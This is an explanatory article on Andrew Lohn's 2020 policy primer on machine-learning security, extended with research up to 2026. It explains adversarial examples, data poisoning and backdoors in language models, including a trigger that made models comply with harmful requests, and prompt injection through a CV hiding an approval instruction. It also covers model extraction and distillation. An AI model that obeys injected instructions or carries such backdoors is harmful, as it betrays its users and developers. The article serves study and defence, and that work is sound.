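# Andrew Lohn's "Hacking AI" (2020), a primer for policymakers on the security of machine learning

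## The report, its author and the machine learning it explains

*Hacking AI: A Primer for Policymakers on Machine Learning Cybersecurity* is a report of about twenty pages on the security of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data. Andrew Lohn, an engineer, wrote it, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in December 2020. Lohn explains, without mathematics, how attackers can make a machine learning system err or reveal information that its owner meant to hide. He then looks at how easy the attacks are and how well defences work, and draws four findings for policy. He wrote mainly for national security officials. He writes that researchers already knew such attacks were possible, but that the subject got too little attention in national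 security circles.

CSET was then not quite two years old, having opened in January 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. In its first two years it concentrated on AI and advanced computing. Its CyberAI Project, where Lohn worked, began in January 2020. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private charity, funded the project with a $2 million grant. CSET's announcement, *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*, names Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown, as principal investigator. Most of the research questions in the announcement concern how automation affects hacking and defence against it, and the security of AI systems themselves comes last, as a further interest. By the time the foundation added another $3 million, CSET described the two subjects as equal halves of the project, and John Bansemer had become the project's director. Lohn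 thanks both Buchanan and Bansemer in the primer for their guidance.

According to his staff page at CSET, Lohn has a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and worked on materials science and nanotechnology at Sandia National Laboratories, NASA, Hewlett Packard Labs and a few start-ups. He moved to cybersecurity and AI at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, where he led research before joining CSET. The primer's endnotes include a 2019 technical paper he wrote with two colleagues on adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err). He later served as a director for emerging technology on the National Security Council staff in 2023 and 2024, was a visiting scientist at MIT FutureTech, and by April 2026 was leading the CyberAI Project, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted when he testified before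 it.

### Earlier papers for policymakers and researchers

Others had written about parts of this subject in the previous sixteen months. In August 2019 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, also for policymakers. Comiter defines an "AI attack" as the purposeful manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. An attacker can do this through the system's inputs or by poisoning the process that creates it. He compares input attacks to the inflatable tanks the Allies used to mislead German reconnaissance before the Normandy landings, which worked because they matched the patterns German analysts were looking for. He proposes "AI Security Compliance" programmes, which regulators would make mandatory for government and other high-risk uses and optional elsewhere. His definition of an attack leaves out copying a model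 or finding out whose medical records were used to train it, because neither causes a malfunction.

In October 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, released a fuller list for comment in a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The draft sorts the field into attacks, defences and consequences, and adds a long glossary. The consequences include leaks of information as well as errors and breakdowns. They are listed separately because the outcome of an attack depends on the defences it meets and may not be what the attacker intended. But the draft was for researchers and practitioners, and a reader without training would struggle to follow its lists of optimisation algorithms. NIST replaced it with a new draft in March 2023.

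The most similar work came from Lohn's own project. In May 2020, Buchanan's *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* set out questions for policymakers and scholars under four headings: offence, defence, "adversarial learning" (the weaknesses of machine learning systems themselves) and overarching questions of strategy. Under adversarial learning, according to CSET's summary, Buchanan asks how to protect these systems against deception and how to keep a system trained on classified data from revealing secrets. These two concerns match the two families of attack that Lohn explains.

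Two months before the primer, Sven Herpig of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, published *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020). Two CSET researchers belonged to the working group that supported the paper. By supply chain, Herpig means the data, tools, services, software and hardware used to develop a model. He shows that most known attack techniques can be used at some point in this chain, and his eight recommendations include fail-safes, which Lohn also favours. Herpig's supply chain does not extend beyond the point at which the model is ready for use.

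Lohn cites only one of these four works, the NIST draft, and nearly all his other endnotes point to technical papers. The primer therefore explains technical research to policymakers more than it builds on the policy papers, and its contribution is in what Lohn chose to include. He covered theft and leakage as well as error, and systems in use as well as their production, in a paper short enough to read in an hour.

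### The Tesla demonstration

The primer opens with a scene in which a driver lets go of the steering wheel. The car accelerates towards distant skyscrapers, then swerves left at a small sticker that could pass for a smudge of paint. Alarms sound, and a voice explains in Chinese that someone has hacked the car's machine learning system.

Lohn took this from a video by Keen Security Lab, the security research team of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab's technical account is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The researchers attacked Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in three ways on a Model S 75 with software from 2018.

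One attack was conventional hacking. The team exploited software flaws to gain full control of the Autopilot computer, injected code into the program that sends steering commands, and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. This worked even at high speed when the car was in adaptive cruise control.

The team also tried to make the windscreen wipers switch on when the glass was dry. Most cars detect rain with an optical sensor, but Tesla used a camera and a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of moisture on the glass. To raise that number, the team took an ordinary camera image, generated fifty random patterns of noise to lay over it, and scored each result with the car's own network. Then they moved every pattern towards the best ones found so far and repeated the process. The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, far above the example threshold of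 0.25, while the picture looked almost unchanged to a person. Nobody can alter every pixel that a camera records on the road, so the team next put a television screen in front of the car. Random black and white specks on the screen had little effect, but a pattern that graphics programmers use to imitate stone or water switched the wipers on.

Tencent Keen Security Lab developed the attack that Lohn dramatises after first trying to hide a real lane marking from Autopilot. That worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the researchers concluded that lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack. They then reasoned that a system so good at finding lanes might also find one that was not there. Three tiny squares were enough to make it do so in a digital image. When the researchers stuck a few small markers on a real road at an intersection,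 the car, steering itself, followed them as if they continued its lane and crossed into the lane for oncoming traffic.

Neither the wiper attack nor the lane attack requires breaking into the car, which supports Lohn's argument. But to develop the attacks, the team took Autopilot's software apart and fed test images directly into its networks. An outsider without that access would probably have had much more trouble.

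Tesla disputed that these attacks mattered on the road. In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the research, the company called the television in front of the windscreen "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It dismissed the lane attack, saying that a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the wheel or brakes and should be ready to do so. Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack in updates before the lab reported the research, and that it had never seen a customer affected. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, praised the work as "solid", The Register (2019) reported.

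Tesla and the researchers were partly talking about different systems when they discussed the lane attack. Tesla included the human driver, while the researchers looked only at the car. They found that it relied only on camera-based lane recognition to decide how to steer during the attack. They wrote that a car that could detect that the false lane led into oncoming traffic should have ignored it.

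### Models, training and deployed systems

That difference between a model and the system around it runs through the primer's explanation of machine learning. Lohn begins with the model, the part that turns inputs into outputs. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there may be a handful or hundreds of billions. In a simple model they might belong to yes/no questions, such as whether more than 40,000 tweets last week carried a certain hashtag. In a neural network they are the strengths of the connections between its units. Lohn uses no formulas, but a little notation makes the later attacks easier to follow. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the output and $\theta$ for all the parameters together. Then

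$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

In Tesla's wiper network, $x$ is the camera image and $y$ is the rain score.

Training is the process that sets $\theta$. In its most familiar form, developers collect $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the average error as small as it can:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

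Here $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The formula does not distinguish the patterns developers want from others in the data, including human prejudice, so the system learns everything it can, a point Lohn calls crucial. Some developers freeze the parameters once training ends, while others let the model keep learning during use.

The finished model then becomes part of a larger product, the deployed system. Lohn's example is a self-driving car with one model for video, another for laser or radar data, and a third that combines their results and decides whether to brake, accelerate or turn. A human driver may also be able to reject the decision before the car acts on it. Fooling one model therefore does not necessarily cause an accident, which Lohn considers the attacker's main difficulty.

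Each family of attack acts at a different point in this chain. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, which alters $\theta$ before the model is in use. An evasion attack leaves $\theta$ unchanged and alters the input $x$, as the stickers on the road did. An attacker can sometimes steal information without changing anything, by recording many inputs and outputs and using them to copy the model or infer facts about its training data.

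None of these routes requires breaking into the target first. Lohn gives the example of a spy drone that an enemy cannot reach. The enemy could make an educated guess about the drone's model, steal the model from the company that designs it, or tamper with public data that its developers rely on. Lohn mentions in a footnote, but does not cover, cruder ways to make a model err, such as changing its parameters one by one or planting bugs in the training software.

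### Three security aims and four findings

Security specialists commonly classify harms by whether an attack compromises confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results stay correct) or availability (the system works when someone needs it). Lohn applies these categories to machine learning. An integrity attack makes a system give wrong outputs, and as of 2020 researchers had focused most on this kind. A confidentiality attack extracts hidden information about the model or the data behind it. Tabassi and colleagues use the same three categories and treat the exposure of personal information as a special case of lost confidentiality. The categories describe effects rather than techniques, so one technique can fall under more than one category. Data poisoning and evasion usually serve to cause errors, but Lohn notes that attackers can also use them against confidentiality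 or availability.

Lohn sets availability attacks aside because they had been the least popular of the three types. An availability attack makes a machine learning system so slow or unreliable that people can no longer use it. Attackers can do this by sending it "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use far more time and energy than usual.

Lohn draws four findings for policymakers from this. Using machine learning means accepting new vulnerabilities, and policymakers have to decide case by case whether the benefits are worth the risk. New defences may give only a short-term advantage over attackers. Robustness is most likely to come from system-level defences, which protect a model through the design of the system around it, such as redundant components and human oversight. For the United States, the benefits of attacking other countries' machine learning systems often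 do not outweigh the drawbacks.

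## Attacks that cause errors: adversarial examples and data poisoning

Lohn carried out an evasion attack to show how little work one takes. He started with a photograph of Healy Hall, Georgetown University's best-known building, and gave it to the image classifier MobileNetV2. The model labeled it a castle with 85.8% confidence, followed by "palace" at 3.17% and "monastery" at 2.4%. "Castle" was a good answer because the model had no category for universities. After the attack, the picture looked the same to a person, but the model labeled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

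Lohn used a published method, projected gradient descent, on a graphics processor that Google provides for free. He made many versions of the attack in one afternoon. None needed more than 20 lines of code, and each could run in about a second because the attack skips training, the slow part of machine learning.

### How the attack works

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the error is small. Projected gradient descent holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image instead. Each step follows this rule:

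$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph, and $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, written as a list of pixel values. $L$ is the same kind of error measure as in training, but the attacker measures it against the answer they want, so $L$ is small when the model is confident that it sees a triceratops. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number for each pixel value, which is how fast $L$ would rise if that value went up slightly. The attack keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that makes $L$ fall. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from where it started. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the change hard to see. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can measure $L$ against the correct label and add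 the step instead of subtracting it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a version with a single step, and offered an explanation of why such small changes work. A linear model shows the idea. Suppose that it has 10,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. For one particular input the total score is +1, which the standard conversion, $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for a score $s$, turns into a 73% probability for the correct answer. The attacker now shifts every input by 0.02, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.0002, but they all pull the same way:

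$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

The score falls from +1 to −1 and the probability from 73% to 27%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

With ten inputs instead of 10,000, the attacker's shift moves the score by 0.002. A model with so few inputs would probably have larger weights, but even weights of 1 would move the score by only 0.2. This is why Lohn writes that models with few inputs are often harder to evade, and that image classifiers, which take every pixel as an input, are so vulnerable.

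Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by tracing how a network's output changes along a straight line from the original image. The output bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption. The sum above explains why the number of inputs matters but does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

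### Attacking an unknown model

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient. Lohn had an exact copy of MobileNetV2. He compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against other drones of the same type. An attacker without a copy can steal one, build a substitute, or use trial and error on the deployed system.

A substitute model can work because adversarial examples often transfer: an image made to fool one model often fools others too. Lohn thought there was a good chance that an unknown classifier would misclassify the altered picture of Healy Hall. Making it label the picture "triceratops" would be harder, because causing a specific error requires more information about the target.

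Adversarial examples made against one network can be less effective against another. In early work, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that recognised handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the examples made against it. The same network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made against a larger network that the researchers had trained to resist such attacks.

### Trials outside the laboratory

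Lohn writes that these attacks are "easy to conduct", but that the difficulty of getting one to the victim varies from case to case. Two years later, he and four RAND researchers helped to measure that difficulty in a trial on a desert property in California, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They filmed a moving Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), to test whether printed patches could fool object detectors, models that find and label the objects in a picture. They took the patch design from *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019), which had shown that a single patch could suppress almost every detection in an image, even of objects far from the patch.

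The patches worked when the team pasted them into images digitally. On a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the best-scoring detector fell from 0.71 to 0.14 with a small patch and to 0.02 with a large one. A patch of random colours made no difference. The team then printed patches on paper four feet square and fixed them to the roof of the Jeep or laid them along its route, but found no frame of video in which they worked as intended.

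The printing seemed fine, because close-up phone pictures of the same patches did produce false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect the problem was scale. In one digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. Some patches came from satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents something 48 metres across, about forty times the width of the printed sheet.

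The authors concluded that such attacks "do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical AI systems", and pointed out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it. But they had little computing power and tested only one kind of patch. They also mostly left out a step that prepares a patch for different angles and sizes, although the one patch they trained at varying sizes did no better.

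*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports more success, with patches that fooled a car detector from above. It calls the threat realistic, though the effect depended on lighting, weather, season and distance. Even a patch that hides a vehicle may itself be easy to detect. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) tested 24 patches for hiding cars, vans, trucks and buses, and found that the patches were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles beneath them.

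The best evidence on commercial products comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. They chose three published methods for hiding a traffic sign from a camera, all of which had worked on models unknown to the attacker. They designed patches using two public detectors, stuck them to stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove four recent car models past at 5 mph. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, each tested three times.

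The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, where it hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against unknown academic models. An attacker could therefore find a completely reliable weakness in one commercial car, but could not assume that other cars shared it.

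Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if it then disappeared for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack succeeds 65% of the time.

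Memory cannot fully explain the results, however, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed to see stop signs had it. The tests also took place in good light on the roof of a car park, with attackers who knew nothing about the cars' models. An attacker with a copy of the right model might do much better.

### Defences against adversarial examples

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. It changes the training formula from the previous section to

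$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that an attacker makes to example $i$. The condition under "max" means that no single value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For each example the program looks for the most harmful change within that limit, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error it causes. In the digit experiment, an early form of this training cut the error rate under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

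Lohn points out that a defence against attackers who keep the average change to an input small may fail against those who keep the largest change small, and vice versa. For example, in an image with 10,000 values between 0 and 1, an attack that shifts every value by 0.02 has an average change and a largest change of 0.02. A sticker that shifts 100 values by 0.5 has an average change of only 0.005, but its largest change is 0.5, 25 times as big. Training a model against the first attack does not prepare it for the second. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem with ordinary image damage, where training on blurred pictures helped a model with other blurred pictures but not with noisy ones.

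Lohn gives two further reasons why the defences of 2020 kept failing. Retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack, so attackers can move faster. Some defences that looked promising on small pictures of handwritten digits also did not work for models that recognise cars and animals in detailed photographs.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, shows how much adversarial training has improved since then. He collected results for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests robust image classifiers with the same set of strong attacks, and compared them with results for ordinary models. The table gives his figures for three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000.

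| Image collection | Largest change allowed per pixel value | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Robustness now reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs less than it used to. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, robust models published in 2020 averaged 60% accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77%. They are still less accurate than the best ordinary models, partly because of differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models only with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Even the best model in the table still misclassifies more than a third of ImageNet photographs after changes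 too small for most people to notice. Progress may also have slowed, since the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

A model can also do well on this test without categorizing images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers. Adversarial training had made these models more resistant to tiny changes to real photographs, and they were right between 42% and 62% of the time under attack. The researchers generated 1,008 images designed to make two of the models confidently choose different labels, such as lion and race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. On the images designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants predicted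 a person's choice about 85% of the time.

Lohn's view that new defences offer only a short-term advantage was somewhat too pessimistic about adversarial training, which has lasted and improved. His point that defences protect only against narrowly defined attacks still holds.

### Data poisoning

Lohn explains data poisoning, an attack on a model's training data, with two invented cases. In one, a manufacturer uses a model to decide how many parts to send to each factory, based on past demand. An attacker alters the records to show that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, Syria receives half its usual oil for tanks the following month. The attacker can later trigger this backdoor by ordering extra screws for Kazakhstan, which causes a shortage in Syria.

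In the other case, the attacker doesn't need to break in. To get malware past an antivirus program, the attacker first releases harmless code that resembles the malware. The program learns that this kind of code is safe and then lets the malware through.

Backdoors are hard to find because training reduces the average error over all examples, including the poisoned ones. If the trigger almost never occurs in normal data, the model can learn the attacker's rule without getting worse at anything else, and ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor. Lohn thinks the victim is more likely to notice when a model has few inputs. Developers can freeze a model to stop further poisoning, but then it cannot adapt to new evasion attacks.

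Lohn also claims that changing a single datapoint can sometimes damage a model. He cites *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017), a paper about linear classifiers, which separate two groups of examples with a straight boundary. One example far from the others can shift this boundary considerably, because it produces a large error that training then tries to reduce. Park and colleagues found that traditional methods were vulnerable to tampered data, including in a case study of heart-rhythm records, and proposed a more resilient method. Lohn wrote "sometimes", but a reader could easily take his claim to cover neural networks, which the paper does not study.

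Much better evidence on large language models, which learn to predict text from vast collections of documents, came in October 2025. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data.

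With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

When Souly and colleagues gave finished models further training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor in these experiments made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

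These results make poisoning look more practical than it did in 2020, but they do not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated behaviours might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Developers can also search the finished model for backdoors or filter the data before training, though finding so few documents among billions of words requires methods that work at that scale.

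### Prompt injection

An attacker can also use text to attack a language model after training. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. The term dates from 2022, so the primer does not cover it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, covers prompt injection. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy divides attacks on predictive AI into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It lists prompt injection under generative AI, along with supply chain attacks, misuse and the security of AI agents.

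In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. As in evasion, the attacker controls only an input and the model's parameters stay the same. But the attacker doesn't need a gradient or a copy of the model, because the hidden sentence is an instruction in ordinary language. If the model can send emails or use other software, the attack can also do much more damage than a wrong label.

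The title refers to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on a database. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by making the database treat the text only as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, since it processes its instructions and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection. Filters for suspicious phrases help little, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends using ordinary software rules to limit what the model can do. For instance, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to any tool its owner would not let a stranger use.

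## Attacks that reveal information: model extraction, membership inference and model inversion

Lohn describes three confidentiality attacks: model extraction, membership inference and model inversion. The system keeps working normally during all three, and the attacker needs only the inputs and outputs that an ordinary user can see, so the owner may not notice.

### Model extraction

In model extraction, the attacker records enough of a model's inputs and outputs to build a close copy of it. Lohn sees two risks: the owner loses control of a model they may not have wanted to share, and the attacker can use the copy to test every other attack. Lohn considers the second risk more serious for security. With a copy of an image classifier, for example, an attacker can test thousands of adversarial examples in private before using one on the real target.

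Copying a simple model takes only a little algebra. Lohn cites *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2016), on models that companies let customers query over the internet. Suppose that a bank's model takes two facts about a customer, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns the probability $p$ that the customer will miss a payment:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

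The attacker wants the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $b$. Reversing the formula turns each probability back into a plain sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Three well-chosen queries then give one unknown each.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $b = 0$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 = -2$ |

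The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate its output for any other input without querying it. For (1, 1), the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.269. Extracting a model of this kind with 100 inputs would take 101 queries. Cases like this are behind Lohn's statement that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to determine how a model works.

This method does not work on large neural networks. Their parameters act through many layers, so the equations are no longer simple sums, and there may be billions of unknowns. Different parameters can also produce identical outputs. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs unchanged, so no number of queries could reveal the original order. Users of a language model also usually receive text, which carries much less information than exact probabilities.

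For such a model, Lohn's "close facsimile" has to mean a model that behaves alike. The attacker collects $m$ inputs $x_j$, records the target's outputs $f_\theta(x_j)$, and trains a different model $g$, with its own parameters $\varphi$, to reproduce them:

$$\min_\varphi \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(g_\varphi(x_j),\, f_\theta(x_j)\big)$$

This is the ordinary training formula with the target model's outputs replacing the correct answers. The copy will probably work well on the kinds of input the attacker tried, but may work poorly on others.

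### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it is a normal part of AI development. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they also distil each other's models. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Distillation is called adversarial when the other model's owner forbids it.

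OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of this. OpenAI has done so since early 2025, and Google published an account of adversarial distillation in 2026. Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 23 February, that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of such accounts. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers and reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026).

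| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
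| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

Anthropic says the seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. All these figures come from Anthropic alone, which competes with the companies it accuses and argues that its findings strengthen the case for controls on chip exports to China. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity.

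The distillers mostly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes out before an answer, because a worked solution teaches another model much more than the answer alone. Anthropic shows users a summary of this reasoning and returns the full version only in a protected form, which the user's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these protected records, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. Another company sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

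Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. These requests contained surveillance records from cameras in Chengdu and passwords for a Russian government database. The customers had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving their requests.

It is much less certain how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. In July, Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had some of China's most powerful models despite making far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax in the February figures. DeepSeek's September count was about eighty times as high, which weakens that argument for its later models but cannot explain the strength of those it had already released. Sokhansanj wants government researchers to determine how large the effect is before Congress adopts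 stronger measures.

### Stolen parameters and learned abilities

In public debate, people often call distillation "model theft", a phrase that also covers breaking into a company and taking the file that holds a model's parameters. A thief who takes the file has an exact copy of the model, with all its abilities, on which to test attacks, whereas a distiller has a different model that has learned some of those abilities. As with any substitute model, adversarial examples made on the distilled model might only partly transfer to the original. The distilled model may also not keep the original's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects.

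Lohn treated the loss of a copy as the lesser of his two risks, but it was the main one in the 2026 dispute because the copied abilities had so much commercial and military value.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April, Lohn (2026) said it was not certain that any of three existing American laws prohibits adversarial distillation. He named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the federal law against economic espionage.

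Sokhansanj describes the legal difficulties in more detail. Distillers do not copy a model's code, and text a machine wrote without enough human authorship has no copyright. Trade secret law protects only information the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough to violate the hacking law. Sokhansanj thinks a case could succeed against distillers who use false identities to regain access after a company has cut them off, because they are then evading a barrier to access.

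His argument on trade secrets partly depends on a premise that is now disputed. He wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. A court might still reject a trade secret claim, but a company that encrypts its model's reasoning has a better argument that it tried to keep that reasoning secret.

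The White House had responded in a memorandum of 23 April. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to Asia Times. The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them detect extraction and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. But Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

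At the same time, Congress was working on the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on 15 April. (Lohn's testimony attributes the bill to the Senate.) The bill would have the Secretary of State assess which foreign entities are extracting the abilities of closed American models and publish a list of attackers, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. Those attackers could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. Lohn thought the bill "might not have the teeth to fully live up to its title" but could help make such extraction explicitly illegal.

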